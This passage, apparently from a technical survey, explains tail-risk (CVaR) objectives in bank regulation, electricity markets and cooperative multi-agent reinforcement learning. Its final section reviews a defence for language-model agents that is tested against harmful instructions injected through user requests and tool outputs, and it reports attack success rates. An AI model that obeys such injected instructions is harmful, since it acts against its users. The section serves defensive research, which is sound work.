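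Other models differ on the direction of the effect. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, built on Basak and Shapiro's approach and found that risk managers tend to reduce market volatility, though sometimes with undesirable side effects. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, found that the limits could raise or lower share volatility, even though they can lead banks to take more risk when volatility is high.

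VoxEU's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* therefore goes too far in stating without qualification that individually optimal risk management makes crises larger and more costly. The models support a weaker claim, that the system can be unsafe even if each bank is safe on its own. Limits may also have benefits that a model of forced selling leaves out. For example, Danielsson and colleagues mention research in which limits curb excessive risk-taking inside an institution.

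### Trading systems that act alike

Automated traders can act together even without a common limit if they have similar models or training data. Suppose two firms use different trading systems, and each system independently misreads a crisis 10 per cent of the time, so both misread it 1 per cent of the time. If the firms switch to copies of a better system that is wrong 6 per cent of the time, each firm is safer, but both misread the crisis together 6 per cent of the time.

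The clearest observed case came in August 2007, before modern AI, when many funds that used quantitative rules to trade shares lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo reconstructed the episode with a simulated strategy and suggested that one or more large funds had sold their holdings quickly, hurting others with similar positions. Their evidence was indirect because they did not have the funds' actual trades.

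The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly correlated positions and respond alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Committee presented this as a possible result of future use, not as something it had observed.

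## Electricity markets: trading risk to align firms with a risk-averse planner

Electricity producers and consumers can insure each other better than banks that hold the same assets, which lose money at the same time. Producers do badly when power is cheap and consumers do badly when it is expensive, so a contract that moves money between them can reduce the risk of both. If they can trade contracts on everything that might happen, and nobody has market power, risk-averse firms acting for themselves make the same choices as a risk-averse planner would, but real markets offer only a few such contracts.

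### Decisions before the weather is known

Power station owners must choose capacity years before they know demand, weather or fuel costs. Operators face a similar problem every day. Coal and nuclear plants may need several hours' notice to change their output, as Cory-Wright and Zakeri (2018) explain in *On Stochastic Auctions in Risk-Averse Electricity Markets With Uncertain Supply*, and nobody knows that far ahead how much power wind farms will supply.

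Gerard and colleagues reduce the problem to one producer, one consumer and two steps:

1. The producer chooses an amount x to produce, at a cost of ½cx².
2. Chance selects one of a finite list of scenarios. The producer can then add an amount x_r at a cost of ½c_r x_r², where c_r depends on the scenario. The consumer buys an amount y, which is worth Vy − ½ry² to it. V and r also depend on the scenario.

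The joint payoff is the consumer's benefit minus the producer's costs. The price of electricity cancels out because the consumer pays what the producer receives. A planner chooses x, x_r and y to maximise either the expected value of this payoff or its value under a coherent risk measure.

In the market, both agents take prices as given. If they are risk-neutral, the equilibrium maximises expected welfare. If they are risk-averse and there are no contracts, the consumer behaves as before, because it decides only after learning the scenario. The producer, however, chooses x with its own bad scenarios in mind, and these may be good for the consumer and for total welfare.

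### How contract prices align the agents

Suppose the agents can also trade a contract on each scenario, which pays 1 if that scenario occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists call these contracts Arrow–Debreu securities and call a risk market complete if every scenario has one.

Gerard and colleagues prove that if the producer and the consumer use the same coherent risk measure, every equilibrium with a complete risk market also maximises total welfare by that measure. If the agents maximise CVaR, the equilibrium therefore maximises tail welfare. This extends a theorem from *Risk Trading and Endogenous Probabilities in Investment Equilibria* (Ralph and Smeers, 2015), which covered producers but not consumers. *Equilibrium, uncertainty and risk in hydro-thermal electricity systems* (Philpott, Ferris and Wets, 2013) gives a converse, that some set of prices always makes the planner's best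 plan an equilibrium. Cherny's *Equilibrium with coherent risk* had earlier established a similar equivalence for financial markets.

The proof works through the contract prices:

1. The prices form a probability distribution. One contract on each scenario adds up to a certain payment of 1, so the whole set must cost 1. Call this distribution μ.
2. Each agent trades until no further trade raises its risk-adjusted payoff. This happens only if μ is a worst distribution for the position that the agent ends up with. Since all agents face the same prices, they now share a worst distribution, even if they feared different scenarios before trading.
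3. Each agent's output or consumption is then also the best choice for a risk-neutral agent that believes μ. In a competitive market, such choices maximise expected welfare under μ.
4. The distribution μ is also a worst one for the total. The agents' risk-adjusted payoffs add up to the expected total under μ, because the contract payments cancel out. A sum of separate worst cases can never exceed the worst case of the sum, so no distribution in the set can give the total a lower expected value than μ does.
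5. Any other plan has at most the same expected value under μ, and its own worst case can only be lower. The equilibrium therefore has the best worst case, which is what the planner maximises.

Step 4 also implies that trading closes the gap between summed individual CVaR and tail welfare. In the earlier coin toss for 8 or 0, with α = 0.5, a contract to share equally gives each player 4 for certain. This raises summed individual CVaR from 0 to 8, the same as tail welfare. The players can do this with scenario contracts if each sells four on the side of the coin on which it wins and buys four on the other side. At a price of 0.5 per contract, each player receives 2 from selling and spends 2 on buying.

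Such a contract can also change what players do. Two cautious players would call off the toss if doing so left each with 3. With the sharing contract, they let it go ahead, and expected welfare and tail welfare both rise from 6 to 8.

How the players split the 8 depends on the contract price. If a contract on heads costs 0.6 and one on tails 0.4, the player who wins on heads can secure 4.8 and the other 3.2, and this is also an equilibrium. The joint payoff is the same on heads and tails, so every distribution is equally bad for the total and the theorem doesn't determine a unique price. Gerard and colleagues show that prices are unique if both agents' objectives are strictly concave, the planner has only one worst distribution, and every extreme distribution in the risk set gives each scenario positive probability.

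In Cory-Wright and Zakeri's model, trading risk reverses the effect of caution on generators' planned output. Generators plan their output hours ahead and pay for each unit they later have to add or cut. Strong wind lowers the price, so a cautious generator gives windy hours extra weight and plans to produce less than a risk-neutral one would. For the system as a whole, however, calm hours cost more than windy ones. Once generators can trade risk, they give calm hours extra weight instead and plan to produce more than risk-neutral generators would.

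If raising and lowering output cost the same, a risk-neutral generator plans for the median of its eventual output. By Cory-Wright and Zakeri's formulas, at one moderate level of risk aversion, the generator instead plans for the 40th percentile without risk trading and the 60th percentile with it. This comparison holds the distribution of eventual output fixed, but in a real market it may change too.

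### What the theorem assumes

Price-taking matters because contracts deal only with risk. Ralph and Smeers let each firm's costs depend directly on what other firms do. With full trading, the firms still come to share a worst-case distribution, but they then act as risk-neutral players with those probabilities, and their game can have a poor equilibrium. Firms with market power would still hold back output, and players who share a reward would still free-ride.

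The agents' risk sets, the sets of distributions that define their risk measures, must also overlap. Suppose that one agent considers only probabilities of drought above 60 per cent, another considers only probabilities below 40 per cent, and a contract that pays 1 in a drought costs 0.5. The first agent gains from every contract it buys and the second from every contract it sells, so they always want to trade more and no equilibrium exists.

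The theorem also requires convex costs and choices that can vary continuously, so it doesn't cover all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to build a plant of fixed size.

*Dynamic Risked Equilibrium* extends the theorem to many periods, with energy storage in batteries and hydroelectric reservoirs. At each step, the agents apply a risk measure to the risk-adjusted value of everything that follows. For an equilibrium to be optimal, these measures must be strictly monotonic, which excludes pure CVaR but allows a mixture of CVaR and the mean.

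### The planner is as bold as the boldest agent

When agents differ in their attitudes to risk, the contract prices must still form a distribution that belongs to every agent's risk set. The planner whose choices the market reproduces therefore uses the intersection of those sets. Because this intersection lies within each agent's set, the planner considers no bad distributions beyond those each agent already considers, and so is never more cautious than any of them. Ralph and Smeers call this planner the least risk-averse agent. It can be less cautious than every real agent. For example, if one agent considers drought probabilities from 10 to 40 per cent and another from 30 to 60 per cent, the planner considers only 30 to 40 per cent.

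When CVaR agents start from the same stated probabilities, their risk sets are nested and the planner's α is the largest of the agents' α values. If one agent is risk-neutral, the planner is too, because that agent can take on everyone else's risk at fair prices.

Trading risk can make a group's tail welfare worse. Suppose two players split the payoff equally and choose between the risky policy from the first section, with joint payoffs of 10, 10, 10 and −6, and the steady policy, which always gives 4. One player maximises CVaR at α = 0.25 and the other is risk-neutral. Without a contract, the cautious player rejects the risky policy because its worst case would be −3 instead of 2. With a contract, the risk-neutral player can guarantee it 2.5 and keep the rest, which averages 3.5. Both prefer this to the 2 they would each get from the steady policy, so the group adopts the risky one.

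| | Expected welfare | Tail welfare, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, steady policy | 4 | 4 |
| Contract, risky policy | 6 | −6 |

Both players are better off by their own measures. But if a joint payoff of −6 also harms other people, or if the risk-neutral player cannot survive a loss of 8.5, the contract makes matters worse. A designer who cares about tail welfare at some α can rely on trading to protect it only if every agent is at least as risk-averse as the designer.

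### Three equilibria without contracts

If the agents can't trade risk, the market may have several equilibria. Gerard and colleagues construct an example with two scenarios, in which both agents consider any probability between one-quarter and three-quarters for each scenario. If the scenarios are equally likely, this range corresponds to CVaR at α = 2/3. The price is higher in the second scenario because the consumer values its first units of electricity more and extra output costs more.

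| | First equilibrium | Second equilibrium | Third equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in the two scenarios | 1.226 and 2.070 | 1.236 and 2.110 | 1.248 and 2.156 |
| Output chosen in advance | 0.162 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Producer's risk-adjusted payoff | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.845 |
| Consumer's risk-adjusted payoff | 2.152 | 2.134 | 2.113 |
| Expected welfare | 3.177 | 3.179 | 3.177 |
| Tail welfare, α = 2/3 | 2.950 | 2.955 | 2.957 |

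The paper swaps the producer's and consumer's payoffs, reporting more than 2 for the producer and less than 1 for the consumer. The figures in the table follow from the paper's own parameters.

The producer's risk aversion sustains the first and third equilibria. High advance output lowers prices, especially in the second scenario, which becomes the worse one for the producer. Giving this scenario extra weight raises the average price the producer expects, so it chooses a high output. When advance output is low, the first scenario is the worse one for the producer. Giving it extra weight lowers the average price the producer expects, so it chooses a low output.

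No equilibrium is better than another for both agents. The third has the highest tail welfare and is the one a risk-averse planner would choose. It is also the only one that remains an equilibrium when the agents can trade contracts on both scenarios. In the first equilibrium, the producer fears the second scenario and the consumer fears the first scenario, so each could profitably insure the other.

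Standard algorithms find different equilibria. Gerard and colleagues ran PATH, a widely used equilibrium solver, from a grid of 10,000 starting prices, and it returned the second equilibrium every time. They also ran tâtonnement, which repeatedly adjusts each price according to the gap between demand and supply, and it reached the first and third equilibria from two different starting points. The second equilibrium is unstable because these adjustments lead away from it after a small disturbance. A researcher who relied on PATH alone would therefore report only the equilibrium that a market adjusting its prices this way is least likely to reach.

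The differences between equilibria in this example are small in practice. Tail welfare differs by less than 0.3 per cent between the best and the worst, and Gerard and colleagues note that only a small range of parameters produces three equilibria. But the example shows that a model of risk-averse firms can produce different results depending on the solver, which is awkward when governments use such models to justify decisions.

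### What a missing contract costs

Much larger losses appear when caution affects how much firms build. Suski, Spyrou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Contract-Based Support Mechanisms for Long-Duration Energy Storage*, modelled a simplified British power system in 2035, with 60 equally likely combinations of weather and gas costs. Investors could build storage that supplies power for 12 hours. The storage's revenue varies greatly from year to year because it depends on the weather and rare periods of very high prices.

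Risk-neutral investors built 16.0 gigawatts of this storage. Investors who weighted the mean at 0.6 and CVaR (α = 0.2) at 0.4 built 7.3 gigawatts. The average electricity price rose from about $270 to $293 per megawatt-hour, and expected unmet demand rose by almost a quarter. Only the storage investors were risk-averse in this comparison.

Suski and colleagues then tested four contracts, each set so that the cautious investors would again build 16 gigawatts:

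| Contract | What the owner is guaranteed | Expected cost to the provider, as a share of the storage's fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Availability payment | A fixed payment for being available, on top of market revenue | 30% |
| Cap and floor | A minimum revenue, in exchange for repaying any above a cap | 14% |
| Spread contract | A fixed margin between buying and selling prices | 2% |
| Revenue contract | A fixed total revenue | 0% |

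The revenue contract costs nothing on average, since investors pay back in good years what they receive in bad ones. The availability payment is nearly the same every year, so it raises investors' revenue without removing much of the risk. It therefore has to be large to attract them, which makes it expensive.

Storage tends to earn most when electricity is expensive, so the revenue and spread contracts also send money to consumers when they need it most. Suski and colleagues found that both contracts improved consumers' own tail outcomes. But an owner with a fixed revenue has little reason to charge the storage when power is cheap and discharge it when power is scarce. The model doesn't measure the resulting loss because it assumes efficient operation throughout, so the 0 per cent in the table probably understates the loss from full insurance.

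### Three contracts instead of four hundred

A complete risk market needs one contract per scenario, which quickly becomes unmanageable. In Shu and Mays (2022), *Beyond capacity*, ten levels of fuel cost, ten levels of demand and four patterns of renewable output produce 400 scenarios. But Shu and Mays found that three well-chosen contracts came close to the complete market's result:

- A futures contract fixes the price of a constant supply of power. It suits baseload plants, which are expensive to build but cheap to run.
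- An option pays the buyer whenever the price exceeds $1,000 per megawatt-hour. It suits peaking plants, which run only when power is scarce.
- A unit-contingent contract covers whatever a wind or solar plant happens to produce.

They used this arrangement as a benchmark for others. Generators gave a weight of between 0.2 and 0.8 to their mean profit and the rest to CVaR at α = 0.7. The losses in surplus, in millions of dollars a year, were as follows:

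| Contracts available | Most cautious generators | Least cautious generators |
|---|---|---|
| All three, with a compulsory quantity of options | 1,044 | 389 |
| Only a load-shaped contract, sold by firms with a mix of plants | 517 | 41 |
| Only a load-shaped contract, sold by each technology separately | 3,500 | 1,243 |
| Only options | 5,042 | 2,448 |

The compulsory options resemble the capacity markets that many regions use to ensure reliable supply. Wind and solar plants are poorly suited to selling them because they may have no power to deliver when it is scarce. With the most cautious generators, the requirement cut renewable capacity from 159 to 107 gigawatts and nearly doubled baseload capacity, while reliability hardly changed. But when only options were available, baseload almost disappeared because no contract protected its owners against ordinary price changes. Shu and Mays therefore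 recommend letting plants with other contracts opt out of the capacity market, with a matching reduction in the capacity the market must buy.

In the load-shaped contract, a supplier sells a fixed amount of energy for the year at an agreed price, spread over the hours in proportion to actual consumption. The contract protects consumers well, but no single technology produces power in that pattern. A firm that owns a mix of plants can match it more closely, which explains the large difference between the two rows. Shu and Mays warn that the contract would therefore encourage suppliers to merge. Larger suppliers could gain power over prices, which would undermine the competition the model assumes.

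### Adding contracts step by step

If a complete market cannot be achieved, a regulator might hope that each new contract brings the market closer to being complete. *On monotone completion of risk markets* (Khajepour, Pritchard and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which this works. It starts with contracts on bundles of scenarios, each of which pays 1 if any scenario in its bundle occurs, and then splits the bundles into smaller ones.

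In the coin-toss example, a single bundle covering both heads and tails pays 1 whatever happens, so trading it reduces nobody's risk and the sum of individual CVaRs stays at 0. Splitting the bundle into one contract on heads and one on tails raises the sum to 8.

Splitting a bundle never lowers the sum of the agents' risk-adjusted payoffs in equilibrium. The agents can still make every earlier trade by buying or selling both halves together, and they can also make new ones. Khajepour and colleagues also prove that prices approach those of a complete market as the bundles shrink.

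One of their examples has 256 scenarios and two agents, with α = 1/5 and α = 1/4. Before trading, the average losses in the two agents' own tails add up to about 2.68. With a contract on every scenario, the sum falls to about 2.38. This is the average of the combined loss over its worst quarter, because the larger α determines the result, as before.

The guarantee covers only the case where each agent's loss in each scenario is fixed before trading starts. Trading then leaves the joint payoff in each scenario unchanged, so expected welfare and tail welfare stay the same, and only the sum of the individual measures improves. When agents also choose what to build or produce, a new contract can change those choices, as it did when the risk-neutral player persuaded its partner to accept the risky policy. Khajepour and colleagues also cite work by Hart showing that a new asset can leave an agent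 worse off, so a rise in the total doesn't mean everyone gains.

### Why full risk trading is rare

Some useful contracts do exist between companies. In *Dynamic Risked Equilibria*, Ferris and Philpott cite an agreement between two New Zealand generators, Meridian and Genesis, that enables more efficient use of hydroelectric and thermal plants. But several obstacles prevent firms from trading every risk.

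The number of scenarios is the most obvious obstacle, though Shu and Mays's results suggest it may be the easiest to overcome. Default is a more serious one. A generator that has sold protection against shortages owes the most when power is scarce, and its own plant may be among those that have failed. Shu and Mays exclude bankruptcy from their model and warn that, in practice, firms might use it as a hedge, keeping the income from a contract in good years and failing to pay in bad ones. Stronger credit requirements would reduce this danger but make selling protection more expensive.

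Even rare defaults can ruin a contract for cautious agents. Suppose the winner of the coin toss refuses to pay its 4 in a fraction d of cases. Each player then ends up with nothing with probability d/2, and as long as this is no more than α, its CVaR is

4 × (1 − d/(2α))

If the insurer defaults in 10 per cent of cases (d = 0.1), the contract is worth 3.6 to a player with α = 0.5 but nothing to a more risk-averse player with α = 0.05. If the players can instead call off the toss and keep 3 each, they accept the contract only when d is at most α/2. The players who most want insurance therefore need the most reliable insurer, with defaults in at most 2.5 per cent of cases at α = 0.05, compared with 25 per cent at α = 0.5.

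Insurance can also reduce effort, as with the storage owner whose revenue is fixed. A player that can add 3 to its payoff at a private cost of 2 will do so if it keeps the whole 3, but not if a sharing contract gives half to its partner. A contract that depends only on outside events, such as wind speed or the coin, avoids this problem because the player keeps the full benefit of its effort. But outside events rarely match a firm's losses exactly, so such a contract usually leaves some risk uninsured.

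### Insurance between artificial agents

Artificial agents could in principle trade risk in the same way. They would need a unit of payment that both value equally, and they would have to agree on a contract before learning the outcome. The payment would have to depend on something that both agents can observe and neither can influence. In games with hidden types, for example, a contract that pays according to a player's type would fail if the player could misreport it.

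Trading risk is in some ways easier during training, because the designer can act as a clearing house that subtracts reward from one agent and adds the same amount to another, so neither can default. The transfers sum to zero, so they change the joint payoff only if they change behaviour. If the agents have different owners, someone must still enforce the payments after training.

It is also doubtful that agents would take prices as given when there are only a few of them, because each can bargain for a better price or refuse to trade. A designer could post fixed prices instead. In the coin toss, a price of 0.5 for each side would lead two cautious players to share equally. In a more complicated game, the designer would have to find prices at which the agents' trades balance, which may require solving much of the planner's problem first.

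If one agent is risk-neutral, full trading makes the whole group behave as if it were risk-neutral, even if every other agent has α = 0.05. Giving every agent the designer's α avoids this. A designer who controls all the agents can also do without contracts by rewarding each agent with the joint payoff.

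## Teams with a common reward: training on the worst episodes

When all agents receive the same reward, none can gain at another's expense, so the only question about risk is how much average reward the team should give up for a better worst case. The joint payoff here counts the common reward once, since counting it once per agent would only multiply every figure by the size of the team. A team can still fail to reach the policy with the best tail welfare, because each agent must act only on its own observations and because training on the worst episodes leaves little data to learn from.

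### Splitting the team's value

Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, too many to compare at every step. Designers therefore often train the agents together, using everyone's information, and then let each act alone. Value factorisation makes this possible by expressing the value of a joint action through individual values, one for each agent's action. Each agent then takes whichever of its actions has the highest individual value.

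*RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes two representative methods. VDN sums the individual values to get the team's value. QMIX allows any combination in which the team's value never falls when an individual value rises. With both methods, the agents' separate best actions form the best joint action according to the learned values.

This no longer holds when each agent maximises its own CVaR. Suppose the team's reward is the sum of two agents' contributions. Each agent can either contribute 3 for certain or bet on the same coin flip, contributing 8 if it wins and nothing if it loses. One agent wins on heads and the other on tails.

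| Joint action | Team's payoff | Expected welfare | Tail welfare, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One gambles | 3 or 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Both gamble | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An agent's own contribution has a CVaR of 3 if it plays safe and 0 if it gambles, so both agents play safe. Their joint payoff is then 6, whereas it would be 8 for certain if both gambled. The result is the same as when two cautious players called off the coin toss, but here the agents have no conflict of interest.

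### RMIX and RiskQ

RMIX was an early attempt to combine CVaR with factorisation. Each agent learns a distribution of possible returns for each of its actions, computes the CVaR of each distribution and takes the action with the highest CVaR. A mixer like QMIX's then combines the agents' CVaRs into one value for the team. Qiu and colleagues state that this value is not the team's CVaR. The agents have no individual rewards to learn their distributions from, so the method uses each agent's own CVaR estimate as a substitute.

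Qiu and colleagues tested RMIX on six StarCraft combat scenarios, with five training runs per method. RMIX generally won more battles than nine earlier methods. But win rates can't show a trade-off between the mean and the tail. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a team that wins with probability p has a CVaR of 1 − (1 − p)/α, or 0 if that is negative, so CVaR never falls as the win rate rises.

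The gains may come from reducing a bias in value estimates rather than from caution about real risks. Learning methods that always pick the action with the highest estimated value tend to overestimate that value, because the highest estimate is often too high by chance. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower α reduces this bias, so CVaR could improve training even for a team that cares only about the average.

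*RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines the condition that RMIX fails to guarantee, which is that the team's best joint action by a risk measure must consist of each agent's best action by the same measure. The main counterexample uses the median, taken as the lower of the two middle values. Each of the two agents can choose an action that contributes 0.25 or 1 with equal probability, or one that contributes 0 or 100 with equal probability. The first action has the higher median for each agent, but if both take the second, the team's median is 100 instead of 1.25. The paper's counterexamples for CVaR use only α = 1, where CVaR equals the expected value, but the same failure occurs in the coin gamble at α = 0.5.

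RiskQ meets the condition by setting each quantile of the team's return equal to a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles at the same rank. A quantile is the payoff at a given rank, such as the 10 per cent mark. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so in this model the team's CVaR is the same weighted sum of the agents' CVaRs. None of the weights is negative, so an agent that raises its own CVaR never lowers the team's.

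But RiskQ can represent only some kinds of teamwork. With fixed weights, its formula treats the agents as if they always had their worst outcomes together, which is the opposite of what happens in the coin gamble. No individual values can add up to the tail welfare in the table, because the two matching pairs would then have the same total as the two mixed pairs, and the actual totals are 14 and 6. A least-squares fit to the four figures favours playing safe if each agent has done so in more than 62.5 per cent of its past choices, and gambling otherwise. The joint action that looks best can therefore depend on what the agents have already tried.

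Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their three more flexible versions did worse than RiskQ on two StarCraft maps. Risk-neutral factorisation has a similar weakness. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses it by repeating the factorisation in rounds, each of which must improve on the previous joint action.

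In the tests, RiskQ did well on tasks with rare large losses:

- Two agents crossed a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 per step and 100 if either fell. RiskQ had the best returns on both grid sizes, ahead of RMIX and DRIMA.
- One car had to follow another to a goal, with a chance of crashing at high speed. RiskQ's agents learned to avoid crashes fastest.
- In a StarCraft battle where one agent acted randomly half the time, RiskQ had the highest win rate.

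RiskQ did poorly when about half the agents acted on a different risk measure from the rest, whether that measure was more or less cautious.

Shen and colleagues report average returns, crashes and win rates, but not the team's CVaR. Their default risk measure was the Wang measure rather than CVaR. It gives the worst quarter of outcomes about 53 per cent of the weight and the best quarter about 8 per cent. Because good outcomes still count, these results don't show how well a team would learn from the worst outcomes alone.

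*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the condition to policy-based training for small local power networks. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents that prepare for the worst model in a set of possible ones. Actions that are robust for each agent may not form the team's robust joint action, much as separate worst distributions may be incompatible.

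### Good strategies that never reach the tail

Learning from the tail is still a problem even when the factorisation is correct. With α = 0.1, each update uses only the worst 100 of every 1,000 episodes. In a team, many of these may be bad only because a teammate was acting at random. If five agents each explore independently in 5 per cent of steps, at least one is exploring in about 23 per cent of steps. Much of the risk that the team learns to avoid could therefore come from exploration and disappear once training ends.

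The worst episodes can also leave out the evidence that a better strategy exists. Suppose a team usually earns 2, but in 5 per cent of episodes it tries a new strategy that always earns 10. None of those episodes falls in the worst tenth, so the CVaR stays at 2 and training does not push the team to use the strategy more often. Using it more often raises the CVaR only once the team already uses it in more than 90 per cent of episodes. If the strategy works only when two agents both choose it, and they choose independently, each must choose it about 95 per cent of the time to reach that threshold.

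This problem is worse than the indifference to outcomes above the tail in the game with bold and careful types, because here the CVaR itself stays at 2 when it could be 10. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it "blindness to success". Its remedy is to start training at α = 1, where every episode counts, and gradually lower α to the target, so that the team can adopt the better strategy before it becomes cautious. In a stag hunt with 5 per cent slips, this schedule might let agents start hunting stag and continue once α is low.

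A second technique in the same paper addresses the shortage of data by sampling dangerous conditions more often than they normally occur, so that more episodes are useful for learning about the tail. The designer must be able to choose the conditions, as in a simulator.

### A plan that the team later rejects

A CVaR objective fixed at the start can also conflict with the same objective applied later. Suppose a team earns 20 on nine missions out of ten. On the tenth, its equipment breaks, and it can either retreat, which is worth 4, or attempt a repair, which is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability.

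Before the mission, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the breakdowns. A repair is worth 5 on average, so a team with α = 0.1 plans to attempt it. If the team applies CVaR again after a breakdown, to the outcomes still possible, it considers only the repair's worst outcome, 0, and retreats instead. Switching lowers the CVaR of the whole mission from 5 to 4 and its mean from 18.5 to 18.4.

The team can avoid this by keeping the η from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula fixed throughout the mission and minimising the average shortfall below it. With η = 20, the average shortfall after a breakdown is 15 for the repair and 16 for the retreat, so the team still attempts the repair. But each agent must know how much the team has earned so far, which may be impossible for an agent that sees only part of the situation.

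Another option is to apply the risk measure step by step from the outset, as the agents do in the electricity storage model. This makes the plan consistent, but the plan in this example is to retreat, which has the lower CVaR for the mission as a whole.

RMIX chooses a new α for each agent at every step, partly to reduce this inconsistency. This is sound in principle, since the team in the example should become risk-neutral after the breakdown. But the component that chooses α learns from the same prediction error as the rest of the network, and nothing makes its choices consistent with a CVaR fixed at the start. RiskQ applies its risk measure anew at each step. Shen and colleagues also tried combining RiskQ with a single-agent learning rule intended to converge to the policy with the best CVaR, but the combination performed poorly.

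### Defending a simulated network

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) directly compares ordinary and CVaR-weighted training. Five agents defended a simulated company network against an intruder for 500 steps per episode. Silva called an episode catastrophic if its average alert level exceeded a threshold meant to indicate that the intruder had compromised many computers.

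| Method | Episodes (runs) | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Catastrophic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200 (1) | −3,937 | −6,226 | 0.015 |
| CVaR-weighted training | 100 (1) | −5,131 | −6,509 | 0.090 |
| Constrained training | 600 (3) | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0.000 |
| Random actions | 140 (3) | −5,149 | −6,737 | 0.107 |
| No action | 140 (3) | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0.000 |

CVaR-weighted training did worse than ordinary training on both measures of the tail. The CVaR-weighted agents had nine catastrophes in 100 episodes, while the ordinary agents had three in 200. Each method was run only once, so the difference could come from chance variation between runs rather than from the method. The CVaR-weighted agents also had only half as many episodes to learn from.

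Silva attributes the poor results to training that was too short to produce the variety of episodes that reweighting needs. This is consistent with the CVaR-weighted agents doing hardly better than agents acting at random. The method learns only from the worst tenth of each batch, or from one episode if the batch has fewer than 20. With batches of eight, the size Silva gives for another method in the study, it would learn from only 12 of 100 episodes. Short training alone is a less likely explanation, since a risk-neutral method with a different network design had a catastrophic rate of 0.010 and a CVaR of −6,108 after 100 episodes.

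Silva's most elaborate method, ACD³-GAT, also includes a CVaR term and had an even lower CVaR of −11,074. But its formula subtracts the term instead of adding it. In a batch of eight, the worst episode's reward signal therefore gets 0.9 times its normal weight instead of extra weight, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of training on the tail.

The constrained method limits disruptive actions. In each episode, the team may restore at most 50 computers, which takes each one offline, and make at most 20 firewall changes. At most ten of the restorations may occur without visible evidence of an attack. Training penalizes each type of action and increases the penalty while the average number of those actions exceeds the limit. Once the team reaches a limit, the system blocks further actions of that type.

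A risk-neutral team with the same kind of network used about 355 restorations per episode and exceeded the limit in every episode. The constrained team used about 16 and exceeded it in two of 600 episodes. The constrained team had no catastrophic episodes, but its CVaR was far worse than that of the ordinary agents. These two measures of tail risk can disagree because one depends on alerts and the other on the simulator's reward.

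The catastrophic rate doesn't measure the quality of the defence well, because agents that did nothing also scored 0.000. These idle agents matched or beat the constrained team on every measure in the table and never took a computer offline. Silva argues that agents which break the downtime limit in every episode are unusable however high their reward. That is a good reason to include downtime in the joint payoff before measuring its tail, but it doesn't show that the constrained team defends better than idle agents.

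### Learning from records

Some teams can't practise and have to learn from records of earlier behaviour. Eldeeb and colleagues study this for drones that collect data from sensors. The drones should keep the data fresh, use little transmission power and avoid risky routes.

CVaR can't protect a team from risks that are missing from its records. Suppose a route gives the team a reward of −50 in one flight out of ten and 10 otherwise. If the team has recorded only three flights, there is a 73 per cent chance that all three went well, in which case the route's estimated CVaR is 10 for every α. Eldeeb and colleagues therefore combine CVaR with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly.

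In one version the drones learn separately, and in another they train jointly through value factorisation. Both versions learned faster than the methods they were compared with, earned higher returns and had the best worst-case performance. Joint training also needed less data. Caution thus improved both average and worst-case performance here, perhaps because overconfidence about poorly recorded actions hurts both.

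### A shared risk budget for a language-model agent

The steps of a single agent's task resemble the members of a team, since they all contribute to one outcome. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use this idea to protect language-model agents that call tools, retrieve documents and carry out plans. All the steps draw on one safety budget:

1. Before each step, the system samples several possible results of the proposed action and scores how harmful each would be.
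2. It takes a weighted average of the highest costs, with more weight on the worst. This is a variant of CVaR, with a recommended tail share of about 0.05.
3. If the average fits within the remaining budget, the agent proceeds, and the system deducts the step's cost.
4. Otherwise, the agent has to propose another action. After several failures, it gives a safe standard response and stops.

Pan and colleagues tested the method with six language models, the newest of them GPT-5.2. Attackers placed harmful instructions either in the user's request or in material that a tool returned. Averaged over four of the models, leaving out the two small ones, the results were:

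| Version | Attacks through the request that succeeded | Attacks through tools that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% | 61.8% |
| Full method | 45.2% | 29.7% | 63.6% |
| Plain average instead of tail measure | 78.9% | 46.8% | 58.9% |
| No shared budget | 85.5% | 55.0% | 62.9% |

The full method reduced successful attacks by about 41 and 39 per cent. Pan and colleagues state 48 and 70 per cent, which doesn't match their own averages. When a plain average replaced the tail measure, the protection almost disappeared. This may be partly because an average is lower than a tail measure, so more actions pass if the budget stays the same. An average with a smaller budget might have worked better. But a looser check should also have let more harmless tasks through, yet the share of completed tasks fell.

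The version without a shared budget did worse than no defence. This is hard to explain, since removing that limit should at worst leave the agent as vulnerable as it was with no defence. Each component's contribution is therefore less certain than the benefit of the whole method.

The budget also doesn't guarantee an equally safe tail for the whole task. A step can pass the check even if it has a small chance of exceeding the remaining budget, because the check averages over the tail. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, about a third of tasks would exceed the budget.

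If team members act at the same time, checking each action separately could also let the team exceed its budget. For example, if 10 units remain and five agents each propose an action with a tail risk of 8, every action passes, but together they could use 40. The team would need to check the joint action or divide the budget among its members in advance.
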